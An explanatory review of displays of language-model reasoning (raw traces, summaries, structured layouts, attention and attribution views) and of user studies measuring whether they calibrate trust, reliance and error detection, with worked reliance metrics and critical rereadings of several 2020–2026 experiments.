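# Do visual explanations of language model reasoning improve trust, error-finding and collaboration?

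## What do these displays show, and what are they for?

Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A visual explanation of a model's reasoning, or "display", is anything a tool shows a person to account for the model's output. It can be text, highlighting on words, a diagram, or a picture of the activity inside the model. Companies that sell models build displays into their products, while academic groups build them as separate tools, some for ordinary users and some for specialists who study how a model computes.

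### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token of a question into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer transforms the numbers and adds information from other positions in the text. The last layer produces a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the computation for the next one. Training on large amounts of text, rather than a programmer, sets the values that control each layer, so even the developers cannot simply look up why a model gave a particular answer.

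A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is text that a model produces, token by token, before its final answer. Researchers first obtained traces by adding worked solutions or an instruction to think step by step to the question, and found that answers to hard problems improved. Developers now train models to write a trace without such prompts. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking*, the model typically restates the question, tries approaches, checks intermediate results and drops the paths that fail. A trace may run from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands, according to OpenAI's equivalent guide, *Reasoning models*.

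The reasoning trace can affect the answer because its tokens stay in the model's input as the model computes the answer. But the answer doesn't necessarily depend on every line of the trace, and the arithmetic inside the model's layers never appears in the text.

A small problem will serve to compare the displays. A warehouse holds 4,312 boxes and ships 1,785. How many remain? The right answer is 2,527. Suppose that a model writes this trace:

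1. Units: 2 is smaller than 5, so borrow from the tens. 12 − 5 = 7.
2. Tens: the 1 is now 0, so borrow from the hundreds. 10 − 8 = 2.
3. Hundreds: the 3 is now 2, so borrow from the thousands. 12 − 7 = 5.
4. Thousands: 4 − 1 = 3.

It then answers 3,527. The mistake is in step 4, where the 4 should have become a 3 after the borrow. This example is invented, but *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a real 97-step trace with the same kind of mistake. The model noted that it had to borrow one from the thousands, then failed to lower the thousands digit.

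### Four families of display

The simplest family of displays is text. A tool that prints the full trace gives the reader all four lines above. Nothing marks the mistake, but a reader who still remembers step 3 at step 4 will catch it. This is easy with four lines and much harder with a long trace. *RETRACE* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) mentions a small DeepSeek model whose output averages over 15,000 tokens on mathematical questions.

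A reasoning summary is a shortened version of the trace, usually written by a model. For the boxes, it might read, "I subtracted column by column, borrowing where needed, and got 3,527." This summary outlines the trace fairly but does not show the mistake.

A post-hoc explanation comes later still, when someone asks the model to justify or assess an existing answer. The model might write out a tidy subtraction that repeats the error, or it might add 3,527 to 1,785, get 5,312 and so expose the error. In both cases the explanation is new text, not a record of how the model reached the first answer.

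Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, distinguish the trace (the tokens before the final answer) from its representation (the form in which a user sees it), because the same trace can be shown in many forms. Structured layouts, the next family, rearrange the trace in space. Felder and colleagues prototyped three for ReTrace, their interactive viewer. A timeline sets the steps out from left to right, with more room for longer stretches. Nested boxes group the steps into phases. A node-link diagram draws each step as a node and joins related steps with lines. All of these layouts require dividing the trace into parts first. In ReTrace, a separate language model does this using a fixed list of reasoning phases, and also writes the labels and short summaries. The reader can open a part to see the original wording.

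For the warehouse problem, a timeline would show four blocks of similar size, one per column of digits. The reader would quickly understand the method but learn nothing about which block is wrong. A node-link diagram could do better if it has a line from step 3 to step 4, since the reader might then check what the borrow did to the thousands digit.

Chen and colleagues go further with ReasonDiag, a viewer with an automatic checker. A language model sorts the sentences of the trace by role (planning, computing, self-checking and so on) and lists the earlier sentences each one depends on. The checker then tests factual claims against web searches. It also translates each step into formulas and runs Z3, a logic-solving program, to test whether the step follows from its premises. ReasonDiag colours suspect steps red and draws arcs from each one to the later steps it affects. A step that seems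 correct but rests on a suspect one gets a red outline. In the boxes example, if the checker works correctly, step 4 turns red and the final answer gets the outline. The red shows only the checker's result and carries no information from the model that did the subtraction. Readers have to allow for mistakes by both the checker and that model.

Marks on words leave the text in place and colour it. There are several sorts, and they rest on quite different calculations:

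- Attention weights govern how much information flows from each earlier token to the current one at a given layer. Felder and colleagues mention viewers for them by Vig and by Pierse. When the model writes the wrong 3, such a viewer might show heavy weights on the 4 and the 1, and little weight on the words about borrowing. That would be suggestive. It would not prove that the borrow had no influence, because information can reach the digit by way of other tokens and layers.
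- Saliency highlighting estimates how far the output would change if a given word changed or disappeared. If the 3 stays just as likely with the words about borrowing removed, those words stay pale.
- Uncertainty colouring shades each token by the probability that the model gave it. If the model gave the 3 a probability of 0.55 and the correct 2 a probability of 0.40, the wrong digit stands out. If the 3 got 0.99, it looks as safe as the rest.

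Internals displays are pictures of a model's internal computation. They include attention highlighting, since its numbers come from inside the model. Felder and colleagues give the example of Healy's animation of the internal vectors of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. More elaborate displays use features, which are patterns of activity that tend to occur with some recognisable content. Researchers name features by looking at the texts in which they occur. An attribution graph shows the active features as nodes between the input words and an output token, with lines for the estimated contribution of each node to the next. In the boxes example, a graph might contain a feature for "borrow pending" that is active at step 3 but has no line to the digit at step 4. It might instead show that the feature did contribute to the digit, but that a stronger contribution from plain 4 − 1 outweighed it.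 The two graphs would point to different faults behind the same written line. Whether a given model has features this clean has to be tested, and readers need some training to use the graph at all. Felder and colleagues also note that such low-level pictures do not help people follow the argument in the trace.

### What commercial products show

Most people who use a reasoning model see a summary of its reasoning. In March 2026, Chen and colleagues listed what seven providers displayed in their chat apps. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI showed summaries, while DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral showed the raw trace.

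The companies' documentation describes a similar arrangement for developers, who reach the models through a programming interface and build their own products on top. OpenAI does not expose the raw tokens and supplies a summary only to developers who ask for one. In its sample, the question is what the capital of France is, and the summary includes first-person remarks that the question is straightforward and that it might be nice to add a hint of the city's charm. A reader learns more about tone from this than about inference. In a later edition of the guide, which recommends GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI repeats that the interface does not return the reasoning text. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes the same arrangement, in which the model generates full thoughts and the customer pays for them but receives only a summary.

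Anthropic has moved furthest from its earlier practice. Its *Extended thinking*, written for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, offered "transparency into its step-by-step thought process". According to the current documentation, no setting gives access to the raw trace. Developers can get only a summary, written by a different model from the one that did the reasoning, and on recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 even the summary is off by default. Chen and colleagues list Anthropic's interface as returning raw reasoning, with Claude Opus 4 as their example, but the company's own newer page should take precedence. Users can't reliably get around the restriction by asking, because several Claude models may refuse to write out their internal reasoning in the answer.

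DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, is the exception among the four. Its interface returns the chain of thought in a separate field beside the answer, according to DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*. OpenAI also makes an exception for gpt-oss, its models with downloadable weights. In *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, OpenAI asks developers who serve these models through a common type of interface to return the raw trace by default, but says its own hosted models will not offer this for now.

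The companies' reasons for restricting access to full traces have little to do with what readers need. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* says the company encrypts traces to prevent distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on the outputs of a better one. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* cites safety as the reason for o3 and o4-mini. These restrictions limit what others can build. Chen and colleagues note that ReasonDiag can still run on a summary if it has dozens of steps, but with less detail. Findings about people who read full traces also may not hold for people who read the summaries in a chat app.

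### What the builders hope to achieve

Builders of these tools make three kinds of claims for them, one of which concerns trust. Chen and colleagues write that traces show how a model produced its output, "thereby facilitating trust calibration for users". Calibrated trust is high where the model is right and low where it is wrong, so a display that calibrates trust must do more than reassure the reader. In the warehouse problem, it would have to make the reader less willing to believe the answer 3,527.

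Another aim is to find errors. Felder and colleagues write that traces help users follow the logic, learn the process "and even debug errors". Google advises developers who get an unexpected response to study the thought summary to see how the model broke down the task. This seems sensible when the model has misunderstood the question, because the summary will probably show the misunderstanding. It is less promising for a small arithmetic slip, such as forgetting to borrow in a subtraction, which the summary may leave out.

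The remaining aim is to let people reason together with the model. Chen and colleagues, citing earlier work, write that a trace can "serve as an interactive medium to steer model output". Google likewise suggests using the summary to correct the model. With the boxes, a user might change step 4 to 3 − 1 = 2 and have the model continue from there. This requires a display that accepts changes, and many do not. ReasonDiag, for example, supports diagnosis but not correction.

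### Distinctions that the claims depend on

A display can misrepresent the model, and readers can also misjudge the display. Faithfulness is the degree to which a display reflects what caused the model's output, and plausibility is the degree to which it convinces a reader. A trace full of restarts may be faithful but unconvincing, while a smooth account of column subtraction may convince readers even if it has no connection with how the model got its digits. Felder and colleagues do not claim that traces match the processes inside the model. Lim and colleagues also do not treat traces as faithful records, citing earlier evidence that such text can misstate what determined an answer.

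How carefully someone reads a trace is separate from how faithful or complete the trace is. Someone skimming the full trace may miss the line "4 − 1 = 3", and a more faithful trace would not prevent that. If a summary omits the line, reading the summary carefully will not recover it.

Finding an error can also mean either spotting a single wrong answer, such as 3,527, or identifying a failure mode, a recurrent way in which a model goes wrong. For a single wrong answer, spotting the slip is enough. A failure mode might be dropping the borrow whenever it reaches the leading digit, and one trace is not enough to tell whether the model does this regularly or slipped once. Someone has to give it many subtractions, with and without such a borrow, and compare the error rates. An internals display might help them choose which subtractions to try, if the same link is missing each time. So a tool that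 is good for checking individual answers may be of little use for learning how a model fails, and vice versa.

Trust is an attitude, the belief that the model can be depended on, while reliance is what a person does with its answer. The two often go together, but a warehouse clerk may trust the model and still redo the subtraction, and a colleague who distrusts it may copy the wrong answer, 3,527, into the order form because the lorry is waiting. Accepting a wrong answer is overreliance, whether or not the person trusts the model. Researchers usually measure trust with rating scales, but they can observe reliance by recording which answers people accept and reject.

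## How can one measure whether trust is well placed?

Whether a rise in trust is good depends on whether the model's answers are right. If a display makes the warehouse clerk more likely to believe any answer the model gives, the clerk saves time when the answer is right but fills in the order form incorrectly when the model gives the wrong answer, 3,527. A trust questionnaire would record the same rise in both cases. To find out whether the trust is well placed, a researcher has to know which answers were right and record what the clerk did with each one.

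### Four outcomes and what to count

Every judgement falls into one of four cells:

| | User accepts | User rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | Correct acceptance | Underreliance |
| Answer is wrong | Overreliance | Correct rejection |

The simplest measures are shares of these cells:

- The acceptance rate for right answers is the share of right answers that the user accepts.
- The underreliance rate is the share of right answers that the user rejects.
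- The overreliance rate is the share of wrong answers that the user accepts.
- Accuracy is the share of all judgements that are correct, whether acceptances or rejections.

Two further measures come from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate how well people tell two things apart from how ready they are to say yes. The theory assumes that each answer gives the user some impression of correctness. Right answers give a stronger impression on average, but the impressions vary around each average in a bell curve, and the two curves overlap. The user accepts any answer whose impression passes a threshold. Discrimination, or d', is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations:

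d' = z(acceptance rate for right answers) − z(acceptance rate for wrong answers)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is 0.84 and z(0.9) is 1.28. A d' of 0 means that the user accepts right and wrong answers equally often. Acceptance bias depends on where the user sets the threshold. The average of the two z values will serve as a measure: above zero, the user leans towards accepting, and below zero towards rejecting. (Textbooks usually give the same number with the opposite sign.)

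In an invented example, a model gives 100 answers, of which 70 are right. A user judges them with no display, with display A, with display B, and with a general warning that the model makes mistakes.

| | Right answers accepted (of 70) | Wrong answers accepted (of 30) | Correct judgements (of 100) | d' | Acceptance bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No display | 56 | 15 | 71 | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| Display A | 63 | 20 | 73 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
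| Display B | 56 | 8 | 78 | 1.46 | 0.11 |
| Warning | 46 | 10 | 66 | 0.84 | −0.01 |

With no display, the user accepts 80% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones. The user therefore makes 71 correct judgements (56 acceptances and 15 rejections), barely more than the 70 they would make by accepting every answer.

Display A raises accuracy to 73, but d' barely changes. The user is more willing to accept answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones, and so rejects seven fewer right answers and accepts five more wrong ones. A study that measured only accuracy would count this as a success, but display A does net harm if accepting a wrong answer is more than 1.4 times as harmful as rejecting a right one.

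Display B is the only real improvement in the table, even though the user accepts fewer answers with it, 64 instead of 71, and might well report less trust. The warning has the opposite fault to display A. It cuts overreliance from 50% to 33%, but the user also rejects 24 right answers.

Real experiments produce results like display A's. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to a model's advice raised "appropriate reliance" by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. This score combines following right advice with overriding wrong advice. But participants overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7%) than without (40.0%), and the paper cautions against taking the gain as evidence that they got better at telling right advice from wrong. The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) cites evidence of results like the warning's: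 measures that slow users down can shift reliance broadly without helping them tell good advice from bad.

The share of accepted answers that are wrong can also be a misleading measure. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) calls this share false trust and points out that a user who judged every answer wrong would do best on it. In the invented example, the warning lowers false trust from 21% to 18%, although users' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones has not changed.

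d' has weaknesses of its own. It depends on the assumption of two bell curves of equal width. Plain subtraction of the two acceptance rates gives a gap of 30 points with no display and 23 with display A, which would suggest that A made discrimination worse. Also, z is infinite at 0% and 100%, so d' has no finite value for a participant who rejects every wrong answer. This happens easily when each person sees only four wrong answers, as in Palod and colleagues' experiment. Researchers then have to pool participants or adjust the rates, and a careful study gives the raw rates as well.

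### What would the user have answered alone?

Acceptance does not always mean reliance. If the clerk has already worked out 2,527 and the model then gives the same number, the clerk accepts it but has not depended on it. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore ask for an answer before showing the advice and for a final answer afterwards. They count only the cases in which person and model disagree and one of them is right:

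- Relative AI reliance: of the cases where the person was wrong at first and the advice was right, the share in which the person switches to the advice.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases where the person was right at first and the advice was wrong, the share in which the person stays with the first answer.

A clerk who first writes 2,537 and then changes it to the model's correct answer, 2,527, adds to the first score. A clerk who first writes 2,527 and keeps it when the model gives the wrong answer, 3,527, adds to the second. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and perfect reliance would score 1 on both.

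Schemmer and colleagues tried the measure on 199 people recruited online, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. All of them saw predictions from a conventional text classifier, not a language model, and about half also saw saliency highlighting on the review's words. The highlighting came from LIME, which fits a simple model around a single prediction to estimate how much each input contributed. The classifier was 86% accurate, but the researchers chose the 16 reviews so that it was wrong on half of them.

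Relative AI reliance rose from 29.6% without highlighting to 38.9% with it, a borderline significant difference (p = 0.05). Relative self-reliance hardly changed (71.9% and 69.5%). Schemmer and colleagues conclude that highlighting reduced underreliance without simply making people follow the advice more often. They also think the high self-reliance without highlighting suggests that people could recognise wrong advice.

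That second reading is doubtful. People kept their right answers 71.9% of the time, so they switched to wrong advice 28.1% of the time, almost as often as they switched to right advice (29.6%). They seem to have been generally reluctant to switch, with little regard to whether the advice was right. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) proposes dividing the rate of following right advice by the rate of following wrong advice. A ratio of 1 means people follow both equally often. For the hotel reviews, the ratio is about 1.05 without highlighting and 1.27 with it, so highlighting may have helped a little, from a very low start.

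In the same experiment, highlighting did not change trust ratings, which stayed at about 4.4 on a seven-point scale. Participants who trusted the classifier more were more likely to switch to its advice when it was right, but also more likely to abandon a right answer when its advice was wrong. Higher trust therefore went with accepting more advice, whether right or wrong, which is acceptance bias.

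Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that people asked for a first answer may stick to it because they have already committed themselves, and that earlier research suggests the procedure itself can reduce overreliance. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments with objective measures of appropriate reliance and found that 20 used such a two-step procedure. Users of chat apps seldom write down their own answer before asking, so these experiments may understate how often those users accept wrong answers.

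### Four choices that decide what a study can show

Whether a display appears to help can depend on the share of wrong answers. Suppose the invented user keeps the same acceptance rates but only half the answers are right. Accuracy is then 65% with no display and about 62% with display A, so the display that seemed to help now seems to hurt. If 95% of the answers are right, display A raises accuracy from about 79% to 87%. With these acceptance rates, display A raises accuracy whenever more than 62.5% of the answers are right, and lowers it below that point.

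There are still good reasons to include many wrong answers. Palod and colleagues made half of theirs wrong because, with a nearly perfect model, people who trust everything are right most of the time and every display seems to work. Having few errors also gives researchers few chances to observe overreliance. But people who keep seeing errors may become more suspicious than they would be with a product that is usually right. Acceptance rates and d' carry over to other settings better than accuracy does, but they may shift too.

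**Natural or planted errors.** Palod and colleagues used wrong answers that DeepSeek's R1 model had produced on difficult examination problems. These are the errors that readers will meet in practice, but researchers can't control where they occur, how many there are or how hard they are to see. Lim and colleagues wanted to compare several formats and to ask readers which step was wrong, so they edited correct traces to contain one error each, either a miscalculation or a false premise, and checked every edited trace by hand. Because they knew where each error was, they could score how well readers located it.

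A planted error may be easier to find than a natural one because it interrupts otherwise sound reasoning. When a model makes its own mistake, the rest of the trace may build on it. Planting errors also lets the researcher set the proportion of faulty solutions, sometimes at an unusual level. In one experiment on interactive layouts, discussed later, nine of every ten solutions contained planted errors, so a participant who always reported an error would have been right 90% of the time.

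People who can solve a problem themselves don't need a display to check the model's answer, so their judgments mostly reflect their own knowledge. Palod and colleagues therefore gave problems from the entrance examination for India's leading engineering colleges to people who had finished secondary school, expecting them to be able to follow an explanation but not solve the problem. Before each problem, they also asked participants whether they knew how to solve it. Among those who saw only the model's answer, people who said they knew the solution judged the answer correctly 80% of the time, compared with 47% for people who said they could not solve the problem. If the groups in a study differed in knowledge, a difference that large could easily hide the effect of a display.

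Excluding people who can check answers also narrows the question, because it rules out one of the main ways a display could help, which is to make answers easier to verify. This benefit is central to the argument of *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023). A finding about people who cannot check the physics may not hold for an engineer who can. Most of the available evidence comes from non-specialists, with novices as the participants in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed.

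Ratings are easy to collect, and researchers have often treated them as a stand-in for performance. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested that assumption in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, using photographs of food. The question was whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients on a plate. A simulated AI, correct 75% of the time, explained its answers either by showing four plates that it classed as similar or by listing the main ingredients that it had recognised.

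In one experiment, 183 people already knew the true fat content and had to predict what the AI would decide. This is a proxy task, a substitute for the work the tool is meant to support. Participants trusted the AI more when it showed similar plates (3.55 against 3.40 on a five-point scale), and 62% preferred that version, but 64% of their predictions were correct with either version.

In the other experiment, 102 people had to decide about the fat themselves. 18 had no AI, 19 saw only its recommendations, and 65 saw recommendations with both kinds of explanation, one in each half of the session. Explanations raised trust from 3.17 to 3.56 and accuracy from 68% to 74%. People now trusted the AI more when it listed ingredients (3.68) than when it showed similar plates (3.44), reversing the earlier preference. But when its recommendation was wrong, they answered correctly only 48% of the time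 with the ingredient list, compared with 63% with the similar plates. When it was right, accuracy was about the same (81% and 78%). Since the question had only two possible answers, these figures convert to a d' of roughly 0.83 for the ingredient list and 1.10 for the similar plates.

A designer who relied on the ratings from the real task would have chosen the version whose users missed more errors. The ratings from the proxy task happened to favour the better version, but performance on that task did not differ between the two. The groups were small and the AI was simulated, though Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results. They suspect the ingredient lists took more effort to evaluate, so people who could ignore them did so and followed the recommendation. When 11 further participants did the real task while thinking aloud,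 eight preferred the similar plates, as most people had in the proxy task. Talking about the explanations probably made them pay more attention, so the method of observation can change the result.

More recent data suggest that trust ratings provide some evidence, though it is weak. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who gave higher trust ratings followed the system's advice more often, with a correlation of 0.425. The ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in this behaviour. The study measured agreement with the advice, which is not always appropriate.

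### Predicting the model's next answer

A simulation test checks whether a person has learned how the model fails, which none of the measures so far does. It asks people to predict the model's output on new inputs, including those it gets wrong. For example, someone who knows that a model drops the borrow at the leading digit should predict 3,313 for 5,204 − 2,891, where the right answer is 2,313.

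Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran such tests before reasoning traces were common. Their models were small classifiers that labelled film reviews as positive or negative, or used a table of personal data to predict whether someone's income was high or low. Participants predicted the model's outputs before and after seeing explanations, and the gain in accuracy measured how much they had learned from the explanations. They predicted the output for a new input in forward tests, and for an altered version of an input in counterfactual tests.

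The controls in such a test matter as much as the idea behind it. Hase and Bansal kept the explained examples separate from the test examples, because an explanation can give away the output people must predict. In the food experiment, by contrast, participants saw the explanation for the same plate whose classification they had to predict. Hase and Bansal also compared the explanations with a baseline of unexplained examples, since people learn something just from watching a model. They balanced the cases in which the model was right and wrong, so that participants could not score well by giving the true answer and assuming the model would agree.

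The participants were 29 undergraduates with quantitative backgrounds, who gave 2,166 responses. Of five explanation methods, only two showed a clear benefit, each in one setting. LIME raised accuracy on the tabular data from 70.7% to 82.0%, and a method that showed similar training examples raised accuracy in counterfactual tests from 63.1% to 72.7%. Both estimates have margins of error of about nine points either way. With so many combinations of method, data and test, one or two apparent successes could also be luck. On film reviews, the best accuracy after any explanation was 66.5%, compared with 50% for guessing.

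In one of the successes, the model had labelled as positive a review that began "Pretty much sucks" but then said the film had a funny moment or two. Before seeing an explanation, three of six participants correctly predicted the model's output for a reworded version of the review. The explanation was a training example that also moved from criticism to approval, saying that a film wasn't great but was perfectly acceptable. After seeing it, five of six predicted correctly.

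Hase and Bansal also asked participants to rate, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". The ratings did not significantly predict who would do better. For the film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with anything from a 2.9-point drop in accuracy to a 5.2-point gain.

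## Does reading a model's reasoning help people judge its answers?

Much of the evidence comes from small classifiers and simulated assistants, but three experiments from 2026 tested the text that reasoning models now write. Palod and colleagues asked people to accept or reject finished answers to hard exam problems. *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) had people solve logic problems alongside a chatbot. *Seeing the Reasoning* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used simple factual questions and varied how sound and how confident the reasoning was. In each case the text seemed to change how people felt about the model or how readily they accepted its answers, but it is much less clear that it helped them tell right answers from wrong ones.

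### Hard problems and five displays

Each participant in the experiment by Palod and colleagues judged eight answers from DeepSeek's R1, half of them wrong, to problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgement on top of a flat $3. They belonged to one of five groups of about 25 people, and each group saw a different display:

- Answer only: the problem and R1's answer.
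- Full trace: R1's reasoning trace as well.
- Summary: a summary of the trace in under 250 words, written by GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model.
- One-sided explanation: a post-hoc argument of up to 250 words that the answer is right.
- Two-sided explanation: up to 250 words on why the answer might be right and up to 250 on why it might be wrong.

Another DeepSeek model, V3, wrote both kinds of post-hoc explanation. For the one-sided kind, V3 was prompted to explain why R1's answer was correct, even when it was wrong. The two-sided kind also required objections, even to correct answers. In one example, R1 evaluates an integral correctly. V3's objections identify no fault in R1's answer, only mistakes that someone might make: mishandling the substitution, or getting −1 instead of 1 in one step and so arriving at option B.

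The table gives the results. Its last two columns are calculated from the acceptance rates published by Palod and colleagues, who do not report those figures themselves. False trust is again the share of accepted answers that are wrong.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements | False trust | d' | Acceptance bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.1% | 47.3% | 0.16 | 0.18 |
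| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.5% | 41.9% | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 57.5% | 43.6% | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% | 0.54 | 0.19 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative" because people accept more answers with them, whether the answers are right or wrong. They say that only the two-sided explanation makes people better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

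Their figures do not support this. People who saw the full trace accepted right answers almost 15 percentage points more often than people who saw only the answer, and accepted wrong answers no more often. The full-trace group also had a slightly higher d', a measure of how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, than the two-sided group. People who saw a summary accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the answer-only group. "Persuasive" fits the one-sided explanation best, since the people who saw it accepted the most wrong answers. But they still accepted right answers 16 points more often than wrong ones, compared with 6 points for the answer-only group.

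The false trust rates are also evidence against the conclusion. Palod and colleagues write that traces and post-hoc explanations significantly increased false trust compared with no explanation, but the rate was highest in the answer-only group, which is the baseline for that claim. They acknowledge this in a footnote and attribute it to the participants' limited knowledge. That may well be the reason, but all five groups came from the same pool of people.

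People who read the trace accepted about 7 points more of both the right and the wrong answers than people who read the two-sided explanation, so the two groups were equally accurate. The two-sided explanation is therefore the better choice when accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one, and the trace is better when the opposite is true.

### How much can 25 people per group show?

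The paper's appendix reports significance tests from a regression that accounts for differences between people and between problems. Each test compares the two-sided explanation with one other display and gives an odds ratio, where 1 means no difference.

The odds of a correct judgement were nearly the same with the trace as with the two-sided explanation (odds ratio 1.01, p = 0.93), but lower with the answer alone than with the two-sided explanation (0.72, p = 0.032). When R1 was wrong, people who read the one-sided explanation had higher odds of accepting its answer than people who read the two-sided one (1.73, p = 0.017). On wrong answers, the two-sided explanation did not differ significantly from the trace, the summary or the answer alone. The claim that traces are uninformative depends on how the trace compares with the answer alone, but none of the tests compares them directly.

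Even the significant result for accuracy is doubtful. In the same appendix, the plain difference between the two-sided and answer-only groups is 7.3 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −2.6 to +17.0, which includes zero. The interval for the odds ratio (0.53 to 0.97) is also narrower than expected from so few judgements. Calculating it from the raw counts gives roughly 0.50 to 1.11.

The d' values are no more certain. Each has a margin of error of about 0.36, even if we treat every judgement as independent, so the difference between 0.16 and 0.57 could be chance. The four explanation groups together made correct judgements 59.1% of the time, against 53.1% for the group that saw only the answer, and that difference could also be chance. A study would need about 90 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a 7-point difference.

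Four of the eight problems were also the same for every participant, so half of all the judgements about wrong answers rest on just two problems. An obvious slip in the trace for either one could change the result for the whole trace group. The experiment is therefore compatible with every explanation having helped a little and with none having helped. It gives no good reason to think the two-sided explanation is better than the trace at helping people tell right answers from wrong ones. There is some evidence, though not strong, that the two-sided explanation leads people to accept fewer wrong answers than the one-sided one.

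### Readers who knew the answer and readers who felt helped

Participants' familiarity with a problem, which made such a difference in the answer-only group, mattered less with some of the other displays. The table gives the share of correct judgements by what they said before seeing R1's answer:

| | Knew the answer | Might solve it | Could not solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 80.0% | 47.4% | 46.7% |
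| Full trace | 63.6% | 61.7% | 58.9% |
| Summary | 79.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% |
| One-sided explanation | 76.9% | 61.0% | 51.2% |
| Two-sided explanation | 61.5% | 64.0% | 56.7% |

People who said they knew the answer did best without an explanation, while everyone else did worst without one. A likely reason is that an explanation can make people doubt a correct solution, but those with no solution have nothing else to base their judgment on.

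However, the first column has too little data to establish this. A figure of 61.5% could be 8 correct judgements out of 13, or 16 out of 26. Palod and colleagues also recommend the two-sided explanation for people who are unsure of their ability. It worked best for people who thought they might solve the problem, but among those who said they could not, the trace had slightly higher accuracy and a slightly lower false trust rate (43.9% against 45.9%).

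After each judgement, participants also said whether the reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of one-sided explanations, 72.4% of two-sided ones, 64.0% of summaries and 56.5% of full traces. Participants therefore found the full traces, which R1 produced while working out its answer, helpful less often than arguments that another model wrote afterwards without seeing R1's reasoning.

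A separate study, *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), found a similar preference. People rated R1's traces as harder to understand and more mentally demanding than the other kinds of reasoning text, including summaries and post-hoc explanations of the same traces. They also rated R1's traces lowest for faithfulness, but that rating is only an impression, since readers couldn't observe what caused R1's output.

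The feeling of being helped was a poor guide for people who read the full trace. They accepted 86.7% of the answers whose traces they found helpful and 35.6% of the others. The published percentages are detailed enough to recover the counts:

- When readers found the trace helpful, they accepted 55 of 62 right answers and 43 of 51 wrong ones.
- When they did not, they accepted 20 of 38 right answers and 11 of 49 wrong ones.

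In the first case, people could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones. In the second, they could do so fairly well, but they also rejected nearly half of the right answers.

The two-sided explanation shows the opposite pattern. Readers who found it helpful accepted 53 of 73 right answers and 30 of 66 wrong ones, while readers who didn't find it helpful accepted about half of each. This is a better argument for the two-sided explanation than the one Palod and colleagues put first, because a display is safer if the people who feel helped by it really are being helped.

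However, participants rated the reasoning after they had accepted or rejected the answer. Someone who had just rejected an answer might call its reasoning unhelpful for that reason, so the judgements may have caused the ratings rather than the reverse.

### Solving problems with a chatbot

In the experiment by Fernandes and colleagues, people had to solve ten logical reasoning problems rather than judge a finished answer. The problems were like those in the American Law School Admission Test (LSAT). In one, people read Voltaire's remark that common sense is not so common and had to choose which of five statements most nearly parallels it. Such problems need careful reading but no specialist knowledge.

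Participants had a chat window beside each problem. They had to send the model at least one message and could send as many more as they liked before choosing their own answer. The researchers picked ten problems on which GPT-5 and the smaller gpt-oss-20b performed equally well, with each model alone getting five right.

The researchers divided 559 participants, all in the United States, into three groups. One group saw only the model's answers, and another saw each answer with a summary of the reasoning. The third saw the full reasoning trace first and had to press a button to reveal the answer. The researchers hoped this delay would encourage people to work out their own answers.

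| | Answer only | Summary | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-5 | GPT-5 | gpt-oss-20b |
| Participants | 187 | 189 | 183 |
| Problems solved, out of 10 | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Participants' own estimate | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |
| Enjoyment, from −3 to +3 | 0.73 | 1.31 | 1.32 |

People who read the summary solved as many problems as those who saw only the answers, and people who read the full trace solved 0.7 fewer, a difference of about half a standard deviation. The researchers had preregistered predictions that both kinds of reasoning text would improve performance and that the summary would give people the most accurate view of how well they had done, but neither prediction held. Both kinds of text increased trust and also enjoyment, which was measured with a questionnaire scale covering how interesting and exciting people found the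 tool.

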